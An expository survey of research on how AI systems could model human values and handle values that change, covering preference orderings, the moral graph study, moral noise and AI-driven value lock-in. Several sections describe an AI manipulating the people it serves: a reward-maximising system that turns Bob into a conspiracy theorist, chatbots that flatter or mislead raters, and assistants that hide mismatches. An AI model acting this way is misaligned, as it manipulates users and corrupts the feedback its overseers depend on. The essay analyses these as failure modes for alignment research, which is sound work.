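At 20 feet, the two models nearly agree, as the two theories of land ownership did in the old disputes. Suppose letting an aircraft through is worth 10 points to the public. Under the black-box rule, the owner can stop aircraft at any height. In the model with reasons, her control is worth more than 10 points only below about 667 feet. She can therefore object to a bomber at 80 feet, but not to an airliner above that height.

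The reasons also help with the next invention. If engineers build a silent aircraft, quiet no longer counts in the sum, and the limit falls to about 167 feet. Nobody can adjust the figure of 30 this way, because it doesn't show how much of it came from noise.

The model with reasons can also be wrong. If an owner cares about control for its own sake, however high the intruder flies, the black-box rule is correct for her. But finding that out requires knowing her reasons.

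### Would a complete ranking be enough?

An economist can object that the black-box rule is just a bad preference ordering, and that the "total with reasons" in the table is itself a utility function. A full description of an outcome would include the height of the aircraft, the noise, the risk of a crash and what the owner has built. A ranking based on such descriptions would already put a farm under distant airliners well above a farm under low bombers.

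Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree that a utility function over whole courses of events can express a great deal, including the wish to keep a promise, which a sum of momentary rewards captures poorly. But they point out that a list of comparisons between whole courses of events would take up an enormous amount of space and give almost no guidance in a new choice. Twenty yes-or-no features can describe 1,048,576 outcomes, which form about 550 billion pairs. An invention that adds one more feature doubles the number of outcomes, and the old list doesn't determine how to rank the new ones.

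The economist can shorten the list by giving each feature a weight, but the features then serve as reasons, and somebody has to find the right ones. Choices alone don't identify them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her purchases are consistent with liking apples more than oranges, but also with a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else.

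The reply also assumes that the complete ranking exists. A landowner in 1850 had no opinion about airliners. Edwin's verdict on the aeroplane depended on where he first saw it, which is a reason to doubt that she had a hidden ranking that her later opinion would have revealed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people left some options unranked, neither preferring one to another nor judging them equally good.

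Some economists try to correct preferences by excluding choices made under addiction or by asking what people would choose with full information. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that these corrections depend on outside judgements, because a preference ordering does not determine which information matters or which conditions distort a choice. An economist could accept this and say that preferences were never supposed to model human values on their own.

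A value learner also needs to account for people's mistakes. Sotala described a test for young children called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, although they understand the rule. A learner that assumed their choices matched their preferences would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

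The children's error is systematic, whereas many AI researchers assume that people usually choose what is better for them and make mistakes at random. If a model puts no limit on the possible errors, behaviour even fits the theory that people are trying to get as little as possible of what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A learner would then give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought.

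### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Sotala set out eight criteria for a better model. The first four concern whether the model is correct, and the other four concern whether a value learner could use it.

1. It should fit what psychologists know about people's values and behaviour.
2. It should allow for the full range of differences between people, including people from different cultures.
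3. It should make predictions specific enough to test.
4. It should fit with what other fields, such as neuroscience and sociology, have found.
5. It should be able to represent any value a person holds, including abstract ones such as freedom from manipulation.
6. It should represent inner conflicts and desires about desires, as when an addict wants a drug and also wants not to want it.
7. It should represent values that change, so that an AI can warn people about choices they will regret and doesn't lock in one set of values.
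8. It should be able to extend existing values to new circumstances, as in the airspace case.

Sotala's own theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. A reward is an immediate good or bad signal. The "value" of a state, in the technical sense, is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on. Animals can't observe their own evolutionary success, so evolution favoured rewards that usually went with it, such as the pleasure of food. An animal learns faster if it groups together situations that lead to similar rewards, even when they look different. Sotala cited an AI system that taught itself to play Atari games. Its internal representation put positions in *Space Invaders* close together if they were worth about the same, including some that looked different.

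Sotala suggested that human values are concepts of this kind. People find certain situations rewarding, form a concept that covers them, and come to feel good about the concept itself. Psychologists call this good or bad feeling *affect*. He called a concept an instrumental value if it loses its appeal when it stops leading to the original reward, and an intrinsic value if it keeps its appeal. On this account, the belief that women belong at home may have started as an instrumental value for people who ploughed and become an intrinsic one for their descendants.

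Sotala's account requires affect to respond to circumstances, and there is some evidence that it does. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when researchers deprived them of salt, they began to want the water before they had tasted it while deprived. Emotions can also respond to situations that nobody has met. The psychologists Roseman and Smith gave the example of a man in a future where people can clone themselves. If he wants to do so and believes he has lost the ability, he will feel sad, much as he would after losing his first love. The two events have nothing physical in common, but in both cases he has lost something he valued.

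Sotala's value learner would judge a new situation by first identifying what the person finds rewarding, which includes physical comfort, emotions, moral intuitions and perhaps basic needs such as autonomy. It would then work out which concepts the person has come to associate with good or bad feelings, and use those associations to rank outcomes. If the ranking was still uncertain, it would simulate the person living in the new situation, estimate how much reward they would receive, and predict how they would come to value it.

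This gives sensible answers in the airspace case. A simulated farmer hardly notices airliners passing at 10,000 feet, but when bombers pass at 83 feet, he can't sleep and loses his chickens. The learner can tell these cases apart without a legal theory of ownership.

### Learning to enjoy what one rejects

The simulation has a weakness, because a person's reward in a situation depends partly on how the situation changes them. Suppose a company sells an implant that makes people enjoy being watched in their own homes. The simulated resident with the implant is delighted, even though the actual resident finds the idea repulsive.

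Sotala foresaw this and added a check, inspired by the AI researcher Paul Christiano's work on agents that do only what their users would approve of. The learner must also judge its actions by the person's present values. If an AI rewriting people's brains would violate those values, the learner may not do it, however happy people would be afterwards.

The check stops the implant, but a slower change can get past it. Suppose the AI merely recommends cheaper flats that happen to have cameras, and after ten years the tenants no longer mind the cameras. They may have approved of every recommendation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with an AI. If a system's only aim is to satisfy expressed preferences, its success doesn't show whether it respected people or changed what they wanted.

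Sotala could apply the check to the whole ten years instead of each step. That would probably catch the cameras, but it would also block changes that people later welcome. Most American parents in 1900 would have rejected the sexual morality of 2000, and many of their great-grandchildren are glad to have it. His theory includes a simulation of what people would come to like and a check against what they believe now, but no rule for deciding when the later view deserves more trust.

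The check also depends on the ability it is supposed to protect, because the learner must already know how a person's present values apply to an unprecedented action to tell whether that person would approve of it. This is easy for rewriting brains, but it is much harder to say whether Ana's neighbours would approve of an AI that persuades them to accept quotas on copying.

This check matters a good deal because Sotala was willing to let the AI influence people. He suggested that when someone's values could develop in several directions, the AI might nudge the person towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, provided the person's present values allowed it.

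When he judged his theory by his own criteria, he thought it handled changing values well and offered a possible way to extend them. He conceded that it was not yet specific enough to make new predictions and did not fully explain inner conflict. It also would not have predicted the known result that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas. The psychological research he cited supports the claim that affect guides many decisions, but it did not test whether simulated reward predicts what people would endorse in a new world.

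### Inferring values from other values

People care about far more than their actions can ever show. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls the problem this creates the *value generalization problem*. For example, de Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a chance to show it by running away from one. A learner's model could be right about every attitude a person has revealed and still contain no information about the rest.

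Statistics can fill some gaps in what we know about people's preferences. Spotify predicts whether someone will like a band they haven't heard, using data about that person and many other listeners. This method fails for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster, because nobody has reacted to it yet. The problem also grows as AI becomes more powerful, because a system that can affect more outcomes needs information about people's views on more of them.

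Yet people often make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because scorpions threaten health and nearly everyone values health. He concludes that human values are less chaotic than many AI researchers think. People value many things because they expect them to lead to other things they value, so a learner can infer one value from another.

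He uses "value" for an outcome together with a number for how much the person would care about it if they encountered it. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake, and the x's are the other outcomes it affects. Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x, according to the person's own beliefs about cause and effect:

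Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o)].

Suppose a farmer values the failure of his farm at −100 and its survival at 0. He believes the farm has an 80 percent chance of failing if aircraft may fly at 83 feet, and a 5 percent chance if he can keep them out. Control of the air at that height is then worth −5 − (−80) = 75 to him. At 10,000 feet the chance of failure is 5 percent either way, so control is worth nothing. The formula shows why control should matter less with height, which was only an assumption in the first table.

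A learner that leaves out these connections can make serious mistakes. De Font-Reaulx imagines Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the standard way to infer a reward from behaviour, may produce a model in which Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. If the flu then died out, an AI that relied on this model would keep arranging vaccinations for her.

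His method works best when an invention changes the means to something people already want. It helps much less with r(o), the part they value for its own sake. If the farmer regards control of the sky as part of owning land, r(o) may be large at every height, and the formula can't show whether it should be.

Several chains of reasons can also explain one action. Miriam may get vaccinated to protect her grandmother, or to keep a job that requires the vaccine. Prior knowledge about her can help us tell which, just as we can guess that Ben picked up a can of anchovies by mistake if we know he hates them. But an invention may separate reasons that no earlier choice had separated. For example, a new vaccine might protect Miriam without stopping her from infecting others.

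De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about a person's false beliefs. His example is a smoker who thinks smoking is nearly harmless and would stop if he knew better. The question is especially important for new technology, because most people start with mistaken beliefs about what it will do. An AI that relies on their beliefs will repeat their mistakes, but if it relies on its own, it may override people on matters where it is wrong.

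He supports his account by citing neuroscience studies in which people seem to calculate expected values, and by noting that strangers easily predict each other's attitudes. He offers an argument and reports no experiment of his own. The scorpion is also an easy case because nearly everyone agrees about it, but people can't easily predict how a stranger would want to count the votes of Ana's copies.

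### Keeping different standards apart

De Font-Reaulx's formula adds everything up into one number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a model should keep different standards separate for longer. They propose that people decide in three stages: *evaluate, commensurate, decide*.

A person choosing whether to emigrate may have to pick between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She first evaluates each country by each of her standards, freedom and material security. She then tries to commensurate them, which means judging how much of one is worth how much of the other in this situation. If she can't, the model leaves the two countries unranked. Finally, she decides using whatever ranking she has.

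In the table of voting rules for Ana's town, the scores for giving everyone a say and for preventing anyone from buying power belong to the first stage, and the averages belong to the second. A model that stored only the averages could not recalculate them if the town came to care less about one of the two reasons. A model with the separate scores could also indicate that the town has not yet decided how to balance them, instead of using a made-up balance.

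Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a standard is often more than a list of features. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knew. Judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action helps them do it. They therefore want the model to contain procedures for making such judgements, which has the advantage that a procedure can be applied to unfamiliar cases. For example, a robot that had learned helpfulness as "carrying bags and opening doors" would be useless to a digital mind, which has no bags or doors, but a robot that had learned to find out what others are trying to do could begin to work out how to help.

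The procedures are hard to learn because people's choices show only their combined result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from large language models, which seem to have learned roughly how people use words such as "helpful", and building that knowledge into a more structured model. That model might still misapply "helpful" in an unfamiliar case, even if it matches how people use the word in familiar ones. They propose this as a research direction in a broad review and did not build or test the full scheme.

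The model can't settle how to balance the standards when people disagree. For systems that serve many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those affected to negotiate standards that suit the system's role. An AI assistant would then follow norms for good assistants instead of maximising anyone's preferences.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collected values from a large number of people and tried to record how they fit together. Their paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, takes its definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria that people use in choices and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something she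 cherishes.

They recruited 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one came from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one was about the weapons rioters used at the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account.

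Many people began with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to when making them. It turned their answers into a *values card*, a short list of things to pay attention to, such as whether the girl could talk to someone with more life experience. About 97 percent of participants ended up with a card, including some who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

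Klingefjord and colleagues compared the cards by asking which values were wiser in a given context, rather than by putting them to a vote. One value counted as wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, because it clarified what mattered in the other or balanced it against other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether those people had become wiser. If a majority agreed that they had, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so being wiser than a highly ranked value counted for more than being wiser than a low-ranked one.

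About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix instead describes the second figure as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which would be a much stronger result.

The researchers tested whether the cards applied beyond the question that had produced them. They showed participants a mixture of cards from all three questions and asked which would be wise to use for the question they had picked. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2 percent of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3 percent of the time. This suggests the cards were not specific to abortion or homework. However, the software had selected the cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own value, which made a good result more likely. All three questions also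 concerned what a chatbot should say to a person, and none involved circumstances that people had never faced.

In a new conversation, an AI system would describe the context, find the most similar context in the graph and follow the highest-ranked card there. One of the researchers tried this with GPT-4, playing a parent whose child refused to take Ritalin, and the cards gave much more specific guidance than general principles did. But the approach resembles Ord's default of giving a new point the value of the nearest known one. It works if the contexts are similar in the way that matters. For Ana's copies, the nearest context might be about twins, immigrants or election fraud, and each would lead to a different card.

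Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the graph may do poorly in situations "wildly different" from any that people have faced. They add that some AI systems are already in such situations, since no human has ever had to choose what billions of people see on Instagram. They hope a more advanced AI could propose new values and arrows, and that people could check them, as participants did with the stories.

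That hope depends on how well people judge such stories. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change sound like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may have come from good storytelling. People may also give reasons that did not shape their judgement. In a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose work Sotala used, people condemned a brother and sister who had slept together once, and cited the risk of birth defects although the couple had used contraception. Haidt concluded that people usually reach a moral judgement by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If so, some values cards may record reasons that people found during the interview and had never acted on. The chatbot's questions about past choices reduce this risk, but people can misremember why they chose something.

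The graph also does nearly the opposite of what de Font-Reaulx recommends, because it filters out instrumental criteria. The criteria that remain are less likely to go out of date. A farmer's card, for example, would mention a good night's rest but not the height of aircraft. But an AI that has only the card must work out which flights disturb his rest, so it still needs the beliefs about cause and effect that de Font-Reaulx put at the centre of his model.

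### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues use the term *thick model of value* for what several of these proposals have in common, a structured representation of values that includes how they relate to each other and what justifies them. They contrast it with preference orderings and with *values-as-text*, the practice of writing principles for an AI in ordinary language and relying on the AI to interpret them.

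Suppose a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. An AI instructed to be helpful could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which, and people who later add "but be safe" can't easily predict how the two principles will interact. Edelman and colleagues compare unstructured text to a programming language with no rules about which kinds of data can go together. They exempt the law from this criticism because lawyers also have precedents and agreed procedures for interpretation. Such procedures can make the reasoning easier to examine, but they don't always produce agreement, since U.S. Supreme Court justices often disagree about searches.

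Proponents of thick models want them to separate values from addictions, fads and social pressure, represent values that people share as a group, and guide decisions in situations that nobody had in mind when they stated the value. They describe four ways to give a model the structure this requires. A model can restrict what counts as a value, as values cards do. It can tie values to real practices, such as a norm that a community follows. It can select values that have proved useful from many points of view, as honesty has. Or it can accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an omission.

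The last of these is the most promising for unforeseen cases. When honesty conflicts with tact, a more comprehensive value, such as respect for one's listener, may explain when each should come first. Someone in Ana's town might propose that nobody should be at the mercy of another person's power. This would explain why everyone needs a say and why nobody should buy an election. It also supports a limit on copying, which protects both of those principles. A link to existing practice, by contrast, is little help when there is no practice yet.

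But structure doesn't remove disagreement. Ana could propose a different comprehensive value, that every mind should be free to live and reproduce as it likes, and the town would have to decide which proposal is the real improvement. Any rule about what counts as a value will also exclude something that someone cares deeply about. Edelman and colleagues treat acquiring wealth as only a means, but a person who takes pride in a family fortune might disagree.

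Their most ambitious suggestion is for AI representatives to negotiate for citizens faster than people can vote, by extrapolating from a structured record of citizens' values. An error in that record would affect many people before anyone had consulted them.

Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical" and acknowledge that few implementations exist. Their main worked example is the moral graph, whose three creators also co-wrote the newer paper, as did Zhi-Xuan. The agreement between these proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

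### The models compared

| Model | What it stores | How it extends to a new case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference ordering | A ranking of options, often as a utility function | Only through features that someone has chosen in advance | Very useful in economics, but people leave some options unranked and make systematic mistakes |
| Sotala | Concepts, the feelings attached to them and the rewards behind those feelings | Simulates the person's reward in the new situation and checks the AI's actions against present values | Research on affect and emotion, but no test of the simulation |
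| de Font-Reaulx | What people value for its own sake, and their beliefs about what leads to it | Calculates how the new outcome affects things the person already values | Neuroscience of motivation and everyday predictions about strangers, but no experiment |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Separate procedures for judging by each standard, and ways of balancing the results | Runs the procedures on the new options and leaves some unranked if necessary | Evidence that some preferences are incomplete, but no test of the whole model |
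| Klingefjord and colleagues | Values cards, their contexts and judgements about which value is wiser | Finds the most similar context and follows its highest-ranked card | A study of 500 Americans with three familiar questions, but no AI trained on the graph |
| Edelman and colleagues | Values with their justifications, social meaning and links to each other | Reasons from the justifications, or looks for a value that improves on the old ones | Few implementations, with the moral graph as the main example |

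## How can an AI tell a considered change of values from noise or its own influence?

A record of someone's values can go out of date. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to help rank patients who need a kidney, and the system learned to rank them from a surgeon's judgements. Last year she put parents of young children first. This year, among similar patients, she favours whoever has waited longest. She may have revised her values after deciding on reflection that having children shouldn't count. She may have been tired on the day she answered. Or she may have picked up the new habit from the rankings the system shows her every morning. Whether the system should follow her old judgements, her new ones or neither depends largely on what caused the difference.

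### How often people contradict themselves

People's moral judgements vary a good deal even within two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, the time spent waiting and any violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 choices each. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions.

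When participants faced the same choice again, they changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the choice. They changed it least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features conflicted.

Someone whose values never change could produce figures like these. If she picks patient A nine times out of ten in a certain close case, a tenth of her answers will differ from her usual one, however much time passes between them. This kind of noise doesn't grow with time, so it helps to check whether disagreement does. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for thousands of new choices. The predictions were less similar when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12) but very unlikely to be due to chance,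 so constant noise doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

They also sorted participants by how steady their answers were and how well their session models agreed. People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those who were unsteady on both measures kept using many features and changed the weight they gave each.

This matters for any system that learns from such answers. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for people unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. In three of four tests, its errors for the unsteady group also increased with the number of choices made since training.

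A person who comes to rely on fewer features may have worked out what she cares about, or she may be bored after 200 questions. A system should follow her later judgements in the first case and probably her earlier ones in the second, but her choices can be identical in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Their study also provides more evidence about instability than about considered change, since few people will revise a moral value during two weeks of survey questions about hypothetical patients.

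An AI system can also mistake a compromise for a change of values. An employee who values honesty may withhold information from a client during a negotiation because her manager told her to. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) use this example in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* to argue that AI systems should reason about values over long periods, because people often make short-term compromises and later return to what they value. An assistant that updated its model of the employee's values every week would conclude that she had stopped caring about honesty.

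### Which of a person's judgements should count?

Suppose a system knew exactly what someone valued at every moment, and how each of its own actions would change that. It would still be unclear what the system should do, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show. They start from the standard formal model of sequential decisions, in which an agent takes an action *a* that moves the world from state *s* to state *s′*, and a reward function R scores the step. They then add a label θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The next state of the world and the next state of mind both depend on the action:

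T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), with each step scored by R_θ(s, a, s′).

The same person can score the same action differently at different times. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob normally scores being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to normal.

A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets −100, then +100, then +100. Three steps are enough for this total to exceed what the system would get without influencing him, so its best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time are maximising roughly this kind of total. They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind. If an action permanently moves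 the person into the state with the higher average score, a system that plans far enough ahead will take that action.

One remedy, scoring everything by the person's original state of mind, protects Bob only if he starts out normal. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under that scoring keeps him one and pulls him back if he recovers, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". In their other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. If outcomes are scored by his original ambition, the AI should encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though he scores every later step at −10.

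They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's score for each step at the time | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's score for everything, looking back at the end | Only the person as the system has changed them gets to judge |
| The score by the person's original state of mind | It can lock in old attitudes, or lead someone into a life they will hate |
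| The scores the person would have given over time without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on that course, and still fails Derek |
| Scores at the time, provided attitudes develop just as they would have without the AI | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| The score for the next step only | It permits quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| The score by one state of mind chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
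| An improvement that every possible state of mind accepts | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The second row resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by flattering or misleading them. Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more belongs in the seventh row.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own suggestion. They call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

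EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ,

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and EU_θ is the expected total score by state of mind θ. Among such policies, the system chooses one that no other can improve on for one state of mind without making things worse for another. This allows some influence, such as teaching that a student welcomes both before and after. For Bob, though, only doing nothing passes the test.

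Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but less so in a different story with the same numbers. Suppose instead that the AI can nag him to exercise. He loathes the first session, loves exercise once he does it regularly, and loathes it again if he stops. Many people would want a friend to push him. Yet the best action under each objective in the table is unchanged, because the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues accept that the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective. A designer could add details, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false and that exercise is healthy, but this means judging which influences are good for people.

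They describe their examples as simple and meant to prove that each objective can fail. How often the objectives would fail with real people is still unknown. They also note that people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Political philosophers often call a government legitimate because of how it gained power and how it rules, even if some of its decisions are bad. One can likewise judge a change of values by how it came about. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that held everyone to their recorded values might avoid causing illegitimate changes, but it would also prevent legitimate ones.

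Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, describes several ways values change. People can replace a value, as when Anna changes her mind about the moral importance of animals and stops eating meat. They can add one, as when someone who values courage comes to value compassion too. Or they can refine one. Clara once thought that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people without lying. For Ammann, these count as real changes only if the person's values could have developed differently. If Clara's idea of honesty could have developed in only one direction, she would have uncovered a value she already had.

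Her main argument that values change is that nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they have no attitude about yet. When they form one, she argues, their values must have changed. This seems too strong, because people who extend a rule about a neighbour's letters to e-mail keep the old value. Her argument works better for cases like Edwin and the aeroplane, where past judgements allowed more than one answer. On her definition, choosing one of those answers changes a person's values even if every old judgement stands. An AI that helps people choose therefore influences their values to some extent, even if it only means to apply them.

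The philosopher Agnes Callard, whom Ammann discusses, gives a clearer example of legitimate change, which she calls *aspiration*. People sometimes pursue something because they hope to learn to value it, as when someone tries to appreciate fine cooking before they can taste what is good about it. A system that recommended only what people already enjoy would hinder this learning.

Aspiration suggests that a change of values is legitimate if the person directs it, but this test isn't enough on its own. Someone could sign an agreement today that makes it very hard to change their mind later. Their present and later selves may disagree, and both have a claim to direct their life. A persuasive system could also lead people to ask for the change it was built to produce.

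Treating all influence by an AI as illegitimate would be just as wrong. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research by Costello and colleagues in which brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. This is nearly Bob's case in reverse, and if the AI did it by giving people accurate evidence, few would call it manipulation. How long a change lasts doesn't show whether it was legitimate, since the chatbot that discussed moral vignettes produced lasting changes in either direction. A more useful test is whether the same method would have persuaded people of the opposite just as easily.

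### How an assistant can hold its user back

A personal assistant may influence its user without trying to persuade them of anything new, simply by reflecting their earlier values back to them. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model what this would do in a changing society. They represent a user's values as a point V, the assistant's picture of those values as a point M, and the values that work best in current circumstances as a point E. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, each step is

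V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

E(t+1) = E(t) + v.

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her. Tomašev and colleagues call this "alignment strength", though it measures influence. The user adapts to her circumstances at rate w, the assistant updates its picture at rate λ, and circumstances change by v at each step.

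After a while, all three points move at the same speed and the gaps between them stay fixed. To move by v per step, the assistant's picture has to be v/λ behind the user. It therefore pulls her back by αv/λ at each step. She has to make up for that and also keep pace with her circumstances, so w × lag = v + αv/λ, which gives

lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × v.

With λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, a user whom the assistant doesn't influence (α = 0) stays 0.04 behind her circumstances. The lag is 0.08 at α = 0.1 and 0.24 at α = 0.5. These figures apply to a long trend in one direction, whereas in the basic simulations the environment drifts at random.

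The user would have trouble noticing the problem. In the model, she uses the assistant with probability exp(−γ × gap²), where the gap is the mismatch between her and the assistant. Nothing else affects how often she uses it. The gap is v/λ = 0.02 however strong the assistant's influence is. With the default γ = 5, she uses it about 99.8 percent of the time, even when she is six times as far behind as she would be without its influence. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. A flattering assistant makes it worse by hiding even this small gap.

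They also simulated sudden shocks, in which the best values jump to a new position. They counted the steps the population needed to regain 90 percent of its earlier utility, which in this model measures how well values fit the circumstances. After a jump of 0.8, recovery took longer when the influence was stronger. After an extreme jump of 1.5, users with α = 0.1 were badly adapted at first but recovered quickly. Users with α = 0.5 were still badly adapted when the simulation ended 120 steps later, and had kept using their assistants. Assistants that updated faster reduced the delay. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

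Tomašev and colleagues describe the result as value lock-in, which usually means fixing a set of values so that later reasons or circumstances can't change it. Their equations produce a milder effect, in which strongly influenced users still catch up, but very slowly. If the environment doesn't change again after the shock and λ and w keep their default values, the remaining distance eventually halves about every 90 steps at α = 0.5, compared with about 32 steps at α = 0.1 and 14 at α = 0.

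The delay can also affect institutions. In an extended model, the environment itself moves partly towards people's average values, at a rate κ. The whole society then changes at the speed

v_outside / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)],

where v_outside is how fast outside forces alone would change it. If κ is also 0.05, society moves at half that speed when α = 0, a third when α = 0.1 and a seventh when α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because slow-changing users delay the institutions and the institutions give users less reason to change.

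### Does falling behind mean being wrong?

The model assumes that the environment fixes the best values and that users do better the closer their own values are to these, so it can't show that adapting is right. Suppose a government begins to reward people who inform on their neighbours. In the model, E moves towards informing, and someone who stays loyal to her friends becomes "maladapted". An assistant that reminded her of her old values would lower her utility, though many people would say it had done her good. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no prescriptive ethical claims, and that resisting a social change may sometimes be a moral necessity.

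In the model, an assistant with an outdated picture of its user pulls her back toward that picture, which delays welcome changes and protects her from unwelcome ones.

The same assumption affects their remedy, which they call *adaptive alignment*. The assistant weakens its pull when the user is far from E, and restores it once she has caught up:

dα/dt = −η × α × ‖V − E‖² + κ′(α_target − α).

Here η and κ′ set how fast the pull weakens and returns. In a simulated shock, varying the pull this way lets a user move away from her old values, while a constant α of 0.8 keeps her near them. It works even better if the assistant also updates its model of her faster. But the assistant needs to know E to calculate how far behind she is, and knowing which values are best would already solve much of the original problem. A company would probably substitute something it could measure, such as what most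 other users now think. The pull would then weaken whenever the user disagreed with the majority.

### When an AI learns from people it has influenced

Lock-in may be more serious when many people share one AI that also learns from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people and one AI who are trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everybody. People treat the report as independent evidence, but it already contains what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, pass their inflated confidence back to the AI, and count the same evidence again in the next round.

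Let *a* be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and *h* the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If

(N − 1) × a × h > 1,

confidence grows faster than the measurements justify, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Below this threshold, it converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough. In simulations, the groups converged on the truth when the product was 0.9, and all 15 settled on a false answer when it was 1.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that the condition doesn't automatically hold for very large groups, since people give less weight to each member of a large group than to a few friends.

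This model concerns a number with a true value, so it applies most directly to factual beliefs, and people's values may have no such number behind them. Double counting still matters for an AI that learns people's values. If the AI recommends longest-waiting-first to every surgeon and then finds that surgeons increasingly favour it, their agreement partly reflects its own advice. If it treats this agreement as new evidence, it will recommend the rule more confidently, which will give the surgeons still more reason to accept it.

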